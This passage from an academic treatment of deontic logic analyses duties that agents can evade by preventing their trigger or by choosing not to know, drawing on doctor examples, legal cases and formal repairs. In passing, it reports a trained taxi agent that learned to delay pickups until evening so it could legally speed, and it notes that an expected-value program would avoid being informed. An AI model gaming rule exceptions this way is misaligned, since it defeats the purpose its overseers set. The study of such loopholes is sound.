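This rule differs from the stit definition on *h*₄, where Uma unplugs the phone but Ann was never going to ring. Under the stit definition, Uma has prevented the trigger even if she can prove that no call would have come. Under section 245, she could avoid the duty by proving this. Putting the burden of proof on her seems right, since she made it impossible to find out whether Ann would have called.

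English law recently rejected the widened trigger in a case about the buyers of three ships, who had not paid their deposits because they had wrongfully kept a condition for payment from being met. According to the UK Supreme Court (2025), arbitrators let the sellers recover the deposits as a debt, the High Court allowed them only damages, and the Court of Appeal restored the debt. In November 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the buyers. BCLP's *Conditions precedent and deemed fulfilment* explains that it rejected a principle going back to a House of Lords decision of 1881, so a seller in this position has no simple claim for the debt. In effect, English law now bans prevention and enforces the ban with damages. Under such a rule, instead of a right to a doctor, Sam would have a right to damages for whatever loss he can prove the doctor's absence caused.

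German law also provides for damages where performance no longer makes sense. In *10 AZR 57/24* (2025), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered a case where an employer was obliged to set the targets an employee had to reach to earn a bonus, but culpably failed to do so in time. Without targets, the trigger for the bonus could not occur, and targets set afterwards could no longer motivate the employee. The court held that in such cases the employee can in principle claim damages instead of performance, which is the step from B to C above.

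These doctrines leave much room for dispute. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Rejects Prevention Doctrine Argument in Breach of Contract Analysis* (2026) reports a July 2026 case in which a plaintiff had not shown that it performed its side of a contract and blamed the defendant for this. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the excuse.

### A trigger outside the agent's control

A drafter can avoid the question of who prevented what by choosing a trigger that the agent can't prevent. Let R be "Ann rings the doctor's number", whether or not anybody hears it. The duty is then

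O[u: R → [u: B]].

Bartha calls a trigger R a circumstance if it is settled that the agent does not see to it that R is false, □¬[u: ¬R], and shows that the duty to respond always detaches when a circumstance holds. If Uma cannot make R false, each of her choices leaves open at least one history on which Ann rings. Suppose she makes a choice on which she doesn't help. On the history where Ann rings, "if Ann rings, Uma helps" is false, so her choice has not guaranteed it and she does wrong. Every choice without help is therefore wrong, which is what O[u: B] means. The argument fails at the first step for the old trigger A, because unplugging the phone leaves no history on which she learns anything.

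Past acts are always circumstances, and so are other people's present acts, by the independence of agents. The weather is also a circumstance, since, as Bartha remarks, someone who has promised to bring an umbrella if it rains cannot stop the rain. An agent's own present acts are almost never circumstances, which is why the duty to murder gently does not detach while the murderer can still refrain.

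Moving the trigger back gives good verdicts on Vera and Uma. Sam is well, so Ann has no reason to ring Vera. She does ring Uma, who then has a duty to help and breaks it. If Ann had not rung her, Uma would have owed nothing, so this construction also handles *h*₄ sensibly.

Hugo's case is harder to classify. When Ann rings his empty house, his duty takes effect, but he can't fulfil it. The minimal models in *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* allow such cases, since what is ideal may be beyond what the agents can do, even together. One could add "and the doctor is within reach" to the trigger, but then Uma could avoid triggering her duty by driving around all evening.

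It is better to change the response. McNamara (2004) argues in *Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency* that a person can have an obligation to *be such that* something holds, without having to bring it about. In an example he takes from Krogh and Herrestad, a manager is responsible for getting a financial statement to the board every month, and an eager assistant sends it without being asked. This fulfils the manager's obligation, although the manager did nothing. If Hugo's duty is that Sam gets help, a colleague who takes his calls can fulfil it for him. If Hugo has arranged no cover and nobody comes, he is in breach. That result is reasonable if he is a doctor who has taken Sam on as a patient, but harsh if he is only a neighbour.

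Uma could keep R false by telling Ann in December never to ring her at home. Moving the trigger back to "Sam is ill" would close that gap, but it would also bind a doctor who is asleep and has no way of knowing. Some triggers can't be moved back at all, because they consist of the agent's own conduct, such as hiring a fiftieth employee. The method is often easy to apply to exceptions. If a tram may speed only when a blocked track has delayed it, it gains nothing by running slowly on purpose. However, the exception has to depend entirely on the outside event. Alcaraz trained a taxi agent that counted as late, and so was free to speed, when it had a passenger in the evening. It couldn't make evening come sooner, but it learned to wait until then before picking anyone up.

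### A duty on the whole course of action

All of these constructions evaluate one choice at a time, but some duties depend on more than one choice. Bartha gives the example of Mary, a secretary who must report to the manager by 8:45 if she is not going to open the office by nine. At 8:45 she is at home with a sick child. She ought to call, but she could still just make it to the office, so her not opening it isn't yet a circumstance and the duty to call doesn't detach. By the time it does, the deadline for calling has passed. The employer with fifty staff all year and no works council avoided a breach for the same reason.

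Bartha suggests using strategies, and Horty worked out a version. As Pigozzi and van der Torre describe it, a strategy specifies a choice at each moment in some stretch of the tree, called a field. One strategy is better than another if all the histories it allows are at least as good as any that the other allows, and not the other way round. The agent ought to do whatever every optimal strategy guarantees. With H for "Sam gets help" and ⊙ for this kind of ought, the duty can be

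⊙[u strat: ¬(N ∧ ¬H)].

The doctor must act throughout the winter so that Sam is never ill without help, which leaves no trigger to avoid. This resembles the wide-scope form, under which Uma committed no breach, but the condition is now Sam's illness instead of the doctor's knowledge of it, and the duty covers everything the doctor does from October on. Vera complies by keeping Sam healthy, and Hugo complies if he leaves a colleague in charge. Uma breaks the duty if she unplugs her phone on the 5th, when Sam is ill, and also if she unplugs it on the 2nd, before he falls ill, a case the narrowed ban missed.

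The drawback is that the breach no longer has an obvious date. A doctor who unplugs the phone at eight can plug it in again at nine, so a monitor can't report a violation until no remaining strategy would get Sam help. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) adds operators for past and future to obligation and choice, which a drafter needs to write deadlines into such duties, but its ideal worlds are still defined relative to single moments.

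The length of the field matters too. Professor Procrastinate, in an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, receives an invitation to review a book. Horty gives the outcomes these values:

| | Writes the review | Does not write it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Declines | 4 | 5 |

If the field includes the later choice about writing, the best strategy is to accept and write, so he ought to accept, even though he would in fact keep putting the review off. If the field contains only the first choice, accepting leads to 10 or 0 and declining to 4 or 5. Neither option is better, so he has no duty to accept. Uma could use the shorter field to defend herself by pointing out that she wouldn't have helped even if she had answered the phone. A code meant to hold people responsible should use the longer field, so that an agent's expected refusal does not excuse avoiding the trigger.

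| Construction | Vera vaccinates | Hugo goes on holiday | Uma unplugs the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on preventing A | breach | breach | breach |
| Ban on N ∧ ¬A | no breach | no breach if he leaves before Sam falls ill | breach |
| Widened trigger, any prevention | owes pointless help | owes impossible help | owes help |
| Widened trigger, bad faith only | owes nothing | owes nothing | owes help, or compensation if help is useless |
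| Trigger moved back to Ann's call | no duty | breach unless someone covers for him | breach if she doesn't help |
| Duty on the whole winter | complies | complies if someone covers for him | breach |

### Merely lowering the trigger's probability

Suppose Uma leaves her phone plugged in but puts it in a drawer under some coats. The phone would wake her nine times out of ten if it were on the table, but only once in ten from the drawer. Ann rings, and Uma sleeps through it.

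Uma did not see to it that A was false, because her choice left open a history on which she hears the phone. Neither ban applies to her, and the widened trigger stays false. Two partners in a practice could get the same result without relying on chance. If each disconnects one of their two lines, Ann can't get through, but neither partner has guaranteed this, since the other might have left a line open.

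The definition is just as unreliable in the other direction. No real flu vaccine always works, so vaccinating Sam wouldn't count as seeing to it that he stays well. Even the plain ban would therefore correctly let Vera vaccinate him, but only because the vaccine might fail.

If the phone can fail even when it is on the table, a duty triggered by Ann's call still holds, because it takes effect whether or not Uma hears the phone. A duty covering the whole winter no longer holds, because no strategy that relies on the phone guarantees help. Leaving the phone on the table and putting it in the drawer each allow both a good and a bad outcome, so neither ranks above the other. Pigozzi and van der Torre show the same problem in Horty's gambling example, where an agent can keep five dollars or stake them and end up with ten or nothing. Without the odds, the logic provides no basis for recommending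 either choice.

A probabilistic version has to put odds on the histories. Let Pr(X|K) be the chance of X given that the agent makes choice K, and let K₀ be a baseline choice. To keep vaccination innocent, X should be "Sam is ill and the doctor doesn't know", N ∧ ¬A, as in the narrowed ban. The agent is in breach when

Pr(N ∧ ¬A | K) − Pr(N ∧ ¬A | K₀) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold that the drafter sets. Say that Sam has a 1% chance of being ill on 5 January, that Ann rings if he is, and that a phone on the table works 90% of the time:

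| Choice | Chance at the baseline | Chance after the choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera's vaccine halves the risk of illness | 0.1% | 0.05% | −0.05 points |
| Hugo leaves on 2 January | 0.1% | 1% | +0.9 points |
| Uma uses the drawer, with Sam already ill | 10% | 90% | +80 points |

With δ at ten points, only Uma is in breach. The numbers are invented, but the gap between her and Hugo is so wide that this result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

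The drafter still has to choose the baseline, K₀. If it is whichever choice makes the doctor most likely to hear, any doctor who doesn't sleep right beside the phone has departed from it. The doctor's normal practice is a fairer standard, provided that it isn't already a habit of avoidance. The comparison also has to run from the original baseline over the whole course of action. Otherwise, ten steps of eight points each could take Uma from 10% to 90% without any step reaching the threshold. Risks to different people have to be added up as well. If a doctor with two thousand patients like Sam disconnects the phone for that evening, the risk rises by only 0.9 points for each patient, but the total comes to eighteen patients who are ill and unheard. By that count, Hugo also needs someone to take his calls.

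Compensation can be proportional to the probability that the breach caused the loss. If any call that Uma hears with the phone in the drawer would also have woken her with the phone on the table, the drawer caused 80 of the 90 missed calls in every hundred. After one missed call, the probability that the drawer caused it is 8/9, and Uma might owe Sam 8/9 of his loss. Section 245 of the Restatement doesn't require this calculation. The test is only whether the breach contributed materially, and the party in breach must prove that it did not.

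Whether Uma does wrong also depends on whose probabilities count. *Time, Chance, and Action* (2013) presents a logic of objective chance and proposes adding the agent's own beliefs about chance as a second kind of probability. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), an agent ought to do what has the highest expected value given its beliefs. On that approach, Uma ought to leave the phone on the table if she believes that the drawer muffles it, and no threshold is needed. If she honestly believes that it rings just as loudly in the drawer, she does nothing wrong by putting it there, though Sam is no better off. It is better to judge what she owes him by the objective chance and to use her beliefs to decide how far to blame her.

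## Duties that begin only when the agent knows

Drafters make knowledge the trigger because nobody can respond to a problem they are unaware of. But this also gives the agent some control over the trigger. Uma can't control whether Sam falls ill, but she can avoid finding out by not answering the door.

### Histories and their values

Pacuit and colleagues model such duties with histories. A global history contains every event that happens, and an agent's local history replaces each event the agent hasn't seen with a clock tick. The agent can't distinguish global histories that give it the same local history up to now, and it knows only what is true in every history it can't distinguish from the actual one.

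Each global history also has a value, which the model takes as given. The definition of duty then has two steps:

- an act is *good* at some point if all the most valuable continuations from there contain it;
- an agent has a duty to perform an act if only that agent can perform it and the agent knows that it is good.

In Uma's case, the histories have these values:

| | Uma treats Sam or offers to | She does neither |
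|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 | 2 |

If Sam is ill, the best continuation contains treatment, so treating him is good. If he is well, treating him is not good, because offering to treat a healthy man embarrasses the doctor, which lowers the value. Sam is in fact ill, but Uma doesn't know this before Ann comes, so she has no duty to treat him. Ann's message rules out the second row, where Sam is well, and Uma then has a duty to treat him.

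Pacuit and colleagues prove that in this model Uma has no duty to treat Sam while she doesn't know that he is ill. The proof doesn't depend on why she doesn't know, so it applies both to the night when she ignores the door and to a night when nobody comes. The model's values also don't depend on how soon Uma treats Sam, so a drafter who wants her to hurry has to give late treatment a lower value.

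Ann's duty to tell Uma follows from the same definition, because the good histories are those in which Sam gets treatment, and he gets it only if Ann tells Uma. But this assumes that Uma will treat him once she knows. If Ann has good reason to believe Uma won't treat him, she has no duty to tell her. A doctor with a reputation for turning people away could therefore hear about fewer patients and have fewer duties, without anybody breaking a rule.

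The model also assumes that Ann never lies. If it contained even one history in which she comes to the door with a false story, Uma could hear her whole message without knowing it was true, and so have no duty. Knowledge in this strict sense is a poor trigger for everyday rules, since hardly any message rules out every other explanation.

### Duties based on justified belief

Pacuit and colleagues therefore add a weaker *default duty*, which depends on justified belief. They arrange the histories in nested sets, with the most plausible in the innermost set. An agent's default duties depend on the smallest set containing any history that fits what the agent has seen. The agent has a default duty to perform an act if the act is good in all the fitting histories in that set.

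Suppose Uma looks out of her window at night and sees Ann running up the path, and in all the most plausible histories that fit this, Sam is ill. Then Uma already has a default duty to treat Sam before Ann reaches the door, and she still has it if she doesn't answer. If a burst pipe is an equally plausible reason for Ann to be running, Uma has no such duty. Uma could have avoided the duty by drawing the curtains at dusk and seeing nothing, but she would have had to do this before there was any sign of the duty.

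Default duties can also end. In another of their examples, Uma is about to inject a hospital patient with a drug *d*, which usually works better than the alternative, *d′*. Rebecca, a nurse, knows that the patient is allergic to *d* and has a duty to say so. Once she tells Uma, Uma's default duty to give *d* is replaced by a duty to give *d′*. A duty based on knowledge can't end this way, because it requires the act to be good in every history the agent can't rule out, and learning more only rules out more histories.

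Even an agent who knows about the need may have no duty if someone else could meet it. Pacuit and colleagues discuss the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. In the account they quote, at least 38 people heard or saw part of the attack, though later reporting cast doubt on that number. Each neighbour knew that the good histories were those in which somebody called the police, but in some of these someone else called. On this analysis, no neighbour had even a default duty to call, although the group had a duty to act. Similarly, if two doctors live next door to Sam and both hear Ann, each can suppose that the other will go, and each remains without a duty as long as they avoid checking whether the other does.

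### Before and after Ann's shout

Grossi, Kooi and colleagues (2021), in *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*, restrict Hansson's rule for O(B|A) to the worlds that the agent can't tell from the actual one. With N for "Sam is ill" and H for "Sam gets treatment",

Oᵤ(H|N) is true when H holds in all the best N-worlds that Uma can't rule out.

They read this as "if Uma knows that Sam is ill, he ought to get treatment". The trigger in the formula is the illness, and Uma's knowledge affects only which worlds the rule applies to. The unconditional Oᵤ(H) means that H holds in all the best worlds that she can't rule out.

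In their version of the story, Sam is a patient at Uma's practice, and Ann shouts in the street that her father is ill. The ranking of worlds comes from a short list of norms. It is best if Sam is not ill (¬N), and next best if he gets treatment in case he is ill (¬N ∨ H). One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every item on the list that the other satisfies. With four worlds, this gives:

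| World | Sam | Treatment | Rank | After the shout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | well | no | best | ruled out |
| *w*₂ | well | yes | best | ruled out |
| *w*₃ | ill | yes | second | possible |
| *w*₄ | ill | no | worst | possible |

Before the shout, Uma can't rule out any of the four worlds. The best are *w*₁ and *w*₂. Sam gets no treatment in *w*₁, so Oᵤ(H) is false and Uma has no duty to treat him. But the conditional duty Oᵤ(H|N) is already true, because *w*₃ is the best world in which Sam is ill.

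Grossi and colleagues treat the shout as a truthful public announcement, which deletes every world where the announced sentence is false. Only *w*₃ and *w*₄ remain. Sam gets treatment in the better of the two, so Oᵤ(H) is now true.

*Epistemic detachment* is the inference from the conditional duty Oᵤ(H|N) and "Uma knows that N" to the unconditional duty Oᵤ(H). It is valid because, if Uma knows that Sam is ill, he is ill in every world she can't rule out. The best of these worlds are then also the best N-worlds, and H holds in all of them. Factual detachment is not valid here, because before the shout Sam is ill and Oᵤ(H|N) is true, but Oᵤ(H) is false.

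### Shutting the window first

Now suppose Uma sees Ann running down the street and shuts the window before Ann shouts. Ann still shouts, but Uma cannot tell whether she has.

The system can represent this, since it allows events that some agents don't notice. Ann shouts only if Sam is ill, while silence is possible in all four worlds. This gives six combinations of world and event, since *w*₃ and *w*₄ can each occur with a shout or with silence, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ only with silence. Uma can't tell any of the six apart. The best are still those in which Sam is well, so she has no duty to treat him. She doesn't help him, and a program that compares her conduct with her duties will find no violation.

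The program will still find one unfulfilled "ought". Sam is well in all the best worlds that Uma can't rule out, so it ought to be that he is well, but he isn't. This comes from Sam's health rather than anything Uma did, and the program would find the same for a doctor who slept through the night. A monitor should therefore check only duties about the agent's own acts.

Ignorance can also preserve a more convenient duty. In another of their scenarios, Driss has promised to be at a party on time and reaches the scene of a car accident. Once he notices it, saving the people in the car takes priority over his promise. If he manages not to notice it, his only duty is still to be punctual, and he can fulfil it.

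### Duties computed from all the facts

Grossi and colleagues also define an *all-things-considered* obligation as the duty an agent would have after learning every true item on a list of relevant facts. In one of their examples, a president knows that there is a world war but not that the enemy has invaded her country by land. Given what she knows, she has no duty to send the army, but all things considered, she ought to send it and not the navy.

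The relevant fact for Uma behind the window is that Sam is ill. Adding this fact removes the worlds where he is well, and in the best remaining world he gets treatment. All things considered, Uma ought to treat him, and shutting the window doesn't change this.

A disciplinary board has to judge Uma by what was still possible at the time, as in Loewer and Belzer's system. If the board's list of facts includes "Sam got no treatment", only *w*₄ is left, and the program will report that Sam ought to have gone without treatment.

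A more serious limitation is that this obligation's definition identifies the duty Uma escaped but doesn't distinguish her from a doctor who was merely uninformed. The definition depends on what is true, not on what the doctor did to avoid learning it, so the same obligation applies to a doctor whom nobody tried to tell.

They also define a *safe* obligation as one that no further true information can defeat. This definition is less useful against chosen ignorance than it looks. An obligation counts as safe only if what it requires is true in the actual world, so nobody can ever breach a safe obligation.

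### Horty's epistemic oughts

John Horty approached the problem through stit logic in a 2019 paper on epistemic oughts. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, set out the three puzzles behind it. Somebody puts a coin on a table and hides it from an agent, who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. The payoffs in euros are:

| Puzzle | Correct bet | Wrong bet | No bet |
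|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In Horty's earlier logic, an agent ought to do whatever all its best choices guarantee, given how the coin actually lies. In the first puzzle, the best choice is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. Both are bets, so the agent knows it ought to bet, although it could have five euros without risk. In the second puzzle, not betting is as good as a correct bet, so the agent has no duty to refrain, even though refraining is the only way to be sure of the ten euros. In the third, the agent knows it ought to win but doesn't know how.

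Horty's solution uses action types, which *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) had added to the logic. "Bet on heads" is the same type of action whichever way the coin lies, but it wins in one case and loses in the other. In the epistemic sense, an agent ought to do only what the best action types guarantee in every situation the agent can't tell apart from the actual one.

In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) proposed an alternative with two kinds of ought. The *objective* ought comes from Horty's earlier logic. For the *subjective* ought, one choice is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well in every situation that the agent can't rule out. In the first puzzle, no choice is better than another by this standard, so the agent has no duty to bet. In the second, not betting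 is better than either bet, so the agent ought not to bet. In the third, either bet is better than not betting, so the agent ought to bet but has no duty to win.

With the values from Pacuit and colleagues, Uma's position is like the first puzzle. Going to treat Sam is better if he is ill, and staying at home is better if he is well. She therefore has no subjective duty to go, although she objectively ought to. In the models that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use, agents always know their subjective duties and can knowingly fulfil them, so they cannot plead ignorance of them. However, an agent can prevent a subjective duty from arising by staying ignorant of the facts.

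### Weighing the possibilities

None of these definitions accounts for how likely Sam is to be ill, apart from the default duty's rough ranking by plausibility. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) instead defines an act as obligatory if it has the highest expected value given the agent's information, treating every world the agent can't rule out as equally likely.

The standard example is the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, water is rising, and the rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. They can block only one. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the shaft they are in, and all ten die if the rescuers block the other. If the rescuers block neither, nine live. Blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If they had all the facts, they ought to block the shaft where the miners are. They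 know that blocking neither isn't the best act available, but it is still the right decision. All-things-considered duties therefore can't guide people who lack the facts, and guessing at what such a duty requires can be reckless.

If Uma believes with probability *x* that Sam is ill, treating him has a value of 1 whether or not he is ill, while staying at home has an expected value of 2(1 − *x*). Going is better when *x* is greater than ½. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, *x* is exactly ½ and the two acts tie, which makes both obligatory in Cignarale's logic. Unlike in the earlier models, the size of the values matters. If leaving an ill man untreated had a value of −8 instead of 0, Uma ought to go once *x* was above 0.1. So if the sight of Ann running makes illness likely enough, Uma already has a duty to go before she shuts the window. Cignarale leaves unequal probabilities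 to future work, but *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* already covers them.

Expected values can also mislead an agent about whether to learn something. Cignarale reworks the two-drug case with a doctor, Alice, and a colleague, Bethany, who knows about the patient's allergy. Drug *d* almost always works, but not on patients with the allergy, while *d′* works on 40% of patients with or without it. Without the information, Alice assigns *d* a value of 50, the average of 100 and 0, and *d′* a value of 40, so she ought to give *d*. Once Bethany tells her about the allergy, *d* is worth 0 and she ought to give *d′*.

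Alice's best option was worth 50 before she knew and is worth only 40 afterwards, so a program that simply chose the higher number would avoid being told. But the patient was always allergic, so *d* could not have worked, and by not telling Alice, Bethany would reduce the patient's chances from 40% to zero. Finding out first is better even from Alice's original point of view, because half the time she would learn that there is no allergy and give *d*, and otherwise she would give *d′*, for an average of 70.

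### Blaming someone who did not know

The definitions fall into three groups according to the information they use. Sam is ill in every case, and the entries show whether Uma has a duty to treat him.

| Basis of the duty | Nobody comes | Uma sees Ann and shuts the window | Uma hears Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts (good act, all-things-considered obligation, objective ought) | yes | yes | yes |
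| What Uma knows (knowledge-based duty, Oᵤ(H), subjective ought) | no | no | yes |
| What she has reason to believe (default duty, expected value) | no | yes, if the sight of Ann makes illness plausible or likely enough | yes |

Only the definitions in the last row can distinguish the case where Uma shuts the window from the case where nobody came to her. A drafter who wants a duty that guides agents and is hard to avoid should therefore normally make justified belief the trigger. An agent can still avoid such a duty by acting before there is any evidence, and preventing that requires a separate duty to find out, like the hospital's duty to be aware of Mary's condition.

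A duty based on all the facts can still play a part in blame if ignorance is an excuse. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, for example, hold that doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but that those who don't know how should be excused. On this approach, Uma failed to do what she objectively ought to have done, and the board has to decide whether her ignorance excuses her. It probably does if she shut the window against the cold, but not if she shut it to keep from hearing Ann. If her duty depended on her knowledge, she would not have violated it and would need no excuse.

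These judgements are compatible because they rely on different information. Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, treats relativity to a body of information as essential to the meaning of "ought" in deliberation. Ann, in the street, can truly say that Uma ought to come, even though Uma has no duty to come given what she knows. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) combines objective, subjective and belief-based oughts with agents' knowledge and intentions in one system. In such a system, a board could record that Uma objectively ought to have treated Sam, had no subjective duty to do so and intended to remain ignorant. The board would still have to decide which intentions defeat the excuse, and courts have their own standards for that.

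A monitor can use the same distinction to look for avoiders. It would compute each agent's duties twice, once from the facts and once from what the agent knew, and list the cases where a duty follows only from the facts. Uma would be on that list, but so would every doctor whose patient fell ill and told nobody, and in a large practice those doctors would far outnumber her.

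## Writing a duty to find out

The obvious way to stop people from choosing ignorance is to give them a duty to know. St. Gibson's hospital, which can't plead ignorance of Mary's heart attack, has such a duty. But its case falls outside the logic that Pacuit and colleagues built for Uma's, in which agents' obligations depend on what they know, because the hospital must ensure that somebody knows. Pacuit and colleagues describe its task as setting up procedures that guarantee the doctor always knows whom to treat.

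The hospital needs rewards and punishments as well as procedures, to make its staff behave as if they shared its ranking of histories. In the model, all agents rank histories in the same way, but a nurse may simply prefer an undisturbed night. Pacuit and colleagues leave open whether agents can be programmed so that one of the best histories results if each does what it knows it ought to do.

A drafter who can't place the agent in an institution like a hospital will want to write the duty to find out directly into the code as OA, where A stands for "Uma knows that Sam is ill", but this is harder than it looks.

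### The guard and the robbery

Lennart Åqvist showed in 1967 what goes wrong. Jones guards a bank, and robbers are inside it. Let *r* be "the bank is being robbed" and K*r* "Jones knows that the bank is being robbed". The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* sets it out, runs roughly as follows:

1. Jones ought to know that the bank is being robbed: OK*r*.
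2. Nobody can know something false, so K*r* entails *r*.
3. In standard deontic logic, whatever an obligatory thing entails is obligatory too.
4. So the bank ought to be robbed: O*r*.

Surely the bank ought not to be robbed, so O¬*r* is true as well, and standard deontic logic doesn't allow both.

Likewise, if Uma ought to know that Sam is ill, it follows that Sam ought to be ill. The ranking that made OA true for her avoided this absurdity only because Sam was already ill in all three of its worlds.

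### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to require Jones to know *whether* the bank is being robbed, O(K*r* ∨ K¬*r*). Hulstijn's *Need to Know* develops this idea by replacing "knowing that" with knowing the answer to a question, and uses it to specify what people need to know for their role in an organisation. Åqvist's argument now yields only O(*r* ∨ ¬*r*), that the bank ought to be robbed or not robbed. This obligation is harmless because *r* ∨ ¬*r* is a tautology and holds in every world.

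It still follows, oddly, that Jones ought to know that the bank is not being robbed (OK¬*r*), although it is being robbed. In every ideal world nobody robs the bank and Jones knows whether anybody does, so he knows that nobody does. The formula correctly describes the ideal worlds, but it doesn't help a guard whose bank is being robbed.

A dyadic duty, O(K*r*|*r*), avoids this because it concerns only worlds with a robbery and says that Jones knows about the robbery in the best of them. Åqvist's argument then gives O(*r*|*r*), "given a robbery, there ought to be a robbery", which is trivial. The problem returns if the drafter allows unrestricted factual detachment, because *r* and O(K*r*|*r*) then give OK*r*, from which Åqvist's argument derives O*r*. If detachment is allowed only once the robbery is settled, O*r* still follows, but only in the harmless sense in which Loewer and Belzer's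 system makes everything settled obligatory.

The two duties also differ on nights without a robbery. A guard who sleeps through such a night breaches the duty to know whether there is a robbery but not the dyadic duty, so a drafter who wants the guard awake every night should use "whether".

Li (2023), in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, keeps the sentence "Jones ought to know that the bank is being robbed" and changes what it means. Li wants the logic to respect a further principle, that nobody ought to know what is false, because nobody can: OK*p* → *p*. Simply adding this principle to standard deontic logic is disastrous. Logicians commonly assume that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, which makes K*p* and KK*p* equivalent. Then:

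1. OKK*p* → K*p* (the new principle, applied to K*p*)
2. OK*p* → OKK*p* (because K*p* and KK*p* are equivalent)
3. OK*p* → K*p* (from 1 and 2)

Everyone who ought to know something would already know it, and nobody could ever breach a duty to know.

Li's solution, which builds on work by Risto Hilpinen, treats knowledge as true belief and makes only the belief obligatory. Each formula is true or false at a pair of worlds, one of which serves as the actual world, and an "actually" operator inside an O refers to that world. "Jones ought to know that the bank is being robbed" then means that the bank is actually being robbed and that Jones believes this in every ideal world. It no longer follows that there ought to be a robbery. The principle OK*p* → *p* holds, and Jones can breach his duty.

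The resulting ideal is strange, because in Li's own model of the story, nobody robs the bank in the ideal world, but Jones believes that somebody does. So it ought to be that there is no robbery and that Jones falsely believes there is one. This result is still better than a duty to have the bank robbed. Counting every true belief as knowledge would also change Uma's case, since her guess at the window would trigger her duty to help as long as she believed it.

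### Why Uma never has a duty to know

All three repairs describe what ought to be the case, regardless of what the guard or the doctor knows. A drafter may also want a duty that depends on what Uma knows, like Oᵤ(H), her knowledge-based duty to treat Sam. But under the definitions of Grossi and colleagues, she can never have a knowledge-based duty to know that Sam is ill while she doesn't know it. The derivation is not in their paper, but it uses only their definitions. N again stands for "Sam is ill", and KᵤN for "Uma knows that Sam is ill".

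1. KᵤN is true in a world if N holds in every world that Uma can't tell apart from it.
2. Being unable to tell worlds apart is an equivalence relation. So if Uma can't tell world *v* from the actual world, the worlds she can't tell from *v* are the same ones that she can't tell from the actual world.
3. Therefore, if KᵤN is false in the actual world, it is false in every world she can't rule out.
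4. Oᵤ(KᵤN) is true only if KᵤN holds in all the best worlds she can't rule out. There is always at least one such world, and by step 3 KᵤN is false in it.
5. So while Uma doesn't know that Sam is ill, Oᵤ(KᵤN) is false.

If she does know, Oᵤ(KᵤN) is true by the same reasoning. She therefore has a duty to know if and only if she already knows. While she doesn't know, it also follows that she ought not to know, because ¬KᵤN holds in all the worlds she can't rule out.

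Using "whether" or a dyadic duty doesn't help here. If Uma doesn't know whether Sam is ill, she doesn't know it in any of the worlds she can't rule out, including those in which he is ill.

The all-things-considered obligation fails in the opposite way. After learning all the relevant facts, Uma would know that Sam is ill, so all things considered she ought to know it. But by the same reasoning she ought to know every other fact on the list of relevant facts, however trivial, including the colour of Sam's curtains if that is listed.

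The derivation concerns only what Uma knows now. What she will know in an hour depends on what she does in the meantime, so it can differ between worlds that she can't yet tell apart. Her duty therefore has to be a duty to do something.

### Steps the agent can recognise

Uma must also be able to recognise the required action without knowing the missing fact. She can't tell whether she can "find out that Sam is ill", since he may be well, but she knows she can answer the door. Pacuit and colleagues make the same distinction with a light switch. After a power cut, people know that they can flip the switch, but not that they can turn on the light, and the model counts only flipping the switch as an action. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, it is a theorem that agents can knowingly do whatever they ought to do in the belief-based sense.

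Gideon Rosen calls duties to take steps to inform oneself "procedural epistemic obligations". Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who should make sure that nobody is standing behind the car before backing up to park. On this account, duties to inform oneself derive from other duties, in this case the duty not to hurt anyone. The driver can look over a shoulder without already knowing whether anyone is there.

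However, people can take a step without learning anything from it. Uma could ring Sam and hang up after one ring, and a nurse could tick the chart without looking at the patient. The drafter should therefore say how the step ends, for example "ring Sam and wait for an answer, and if nobody answers, go next door". A duty of this kind is also easier to monitor than a duty to know, because the telephone company has a record of Uma's call but there is no record of what she knew.

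### When checking is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs seems poor advice, while a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help.

Some checks are unnecessary because the answer wouldn't change what the agent should do. By Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, if one act is better than another whether or not P is true, an agent may as well choose it without checking P. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) discusses a version for duties, in which you ought to do A "without examining C" if you ought to do A given C and also given ¬C. A doctor who would send the same ambulance for a stroke as for a heart attack needn't find out which the patient is having before sending it.

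The drafter needs numbers for the remaining checks. Suppose Sam has a 0.1 chance of being ill, he loses 100 if he is ill and nobody helps, and Uma loses 2 by checking. For simplicity, assume that helping involves no loss and that a check always reveals the illness in time.

| | Loss if Sam is ill (0.1) | Loss if Sam is well (0.9) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma checks, and helps if he is ill | 2 | 2 | 2 |
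| Uma doesn't check | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Checking has the lower expected loss, so she ought to check. In general, with *p* for the chance of illness, *L* for the loss and *c* for the cost of checking, a check is owed when

*pL* > *c*.

With these figures, Uma ought to check whenever the chance is above 2%.

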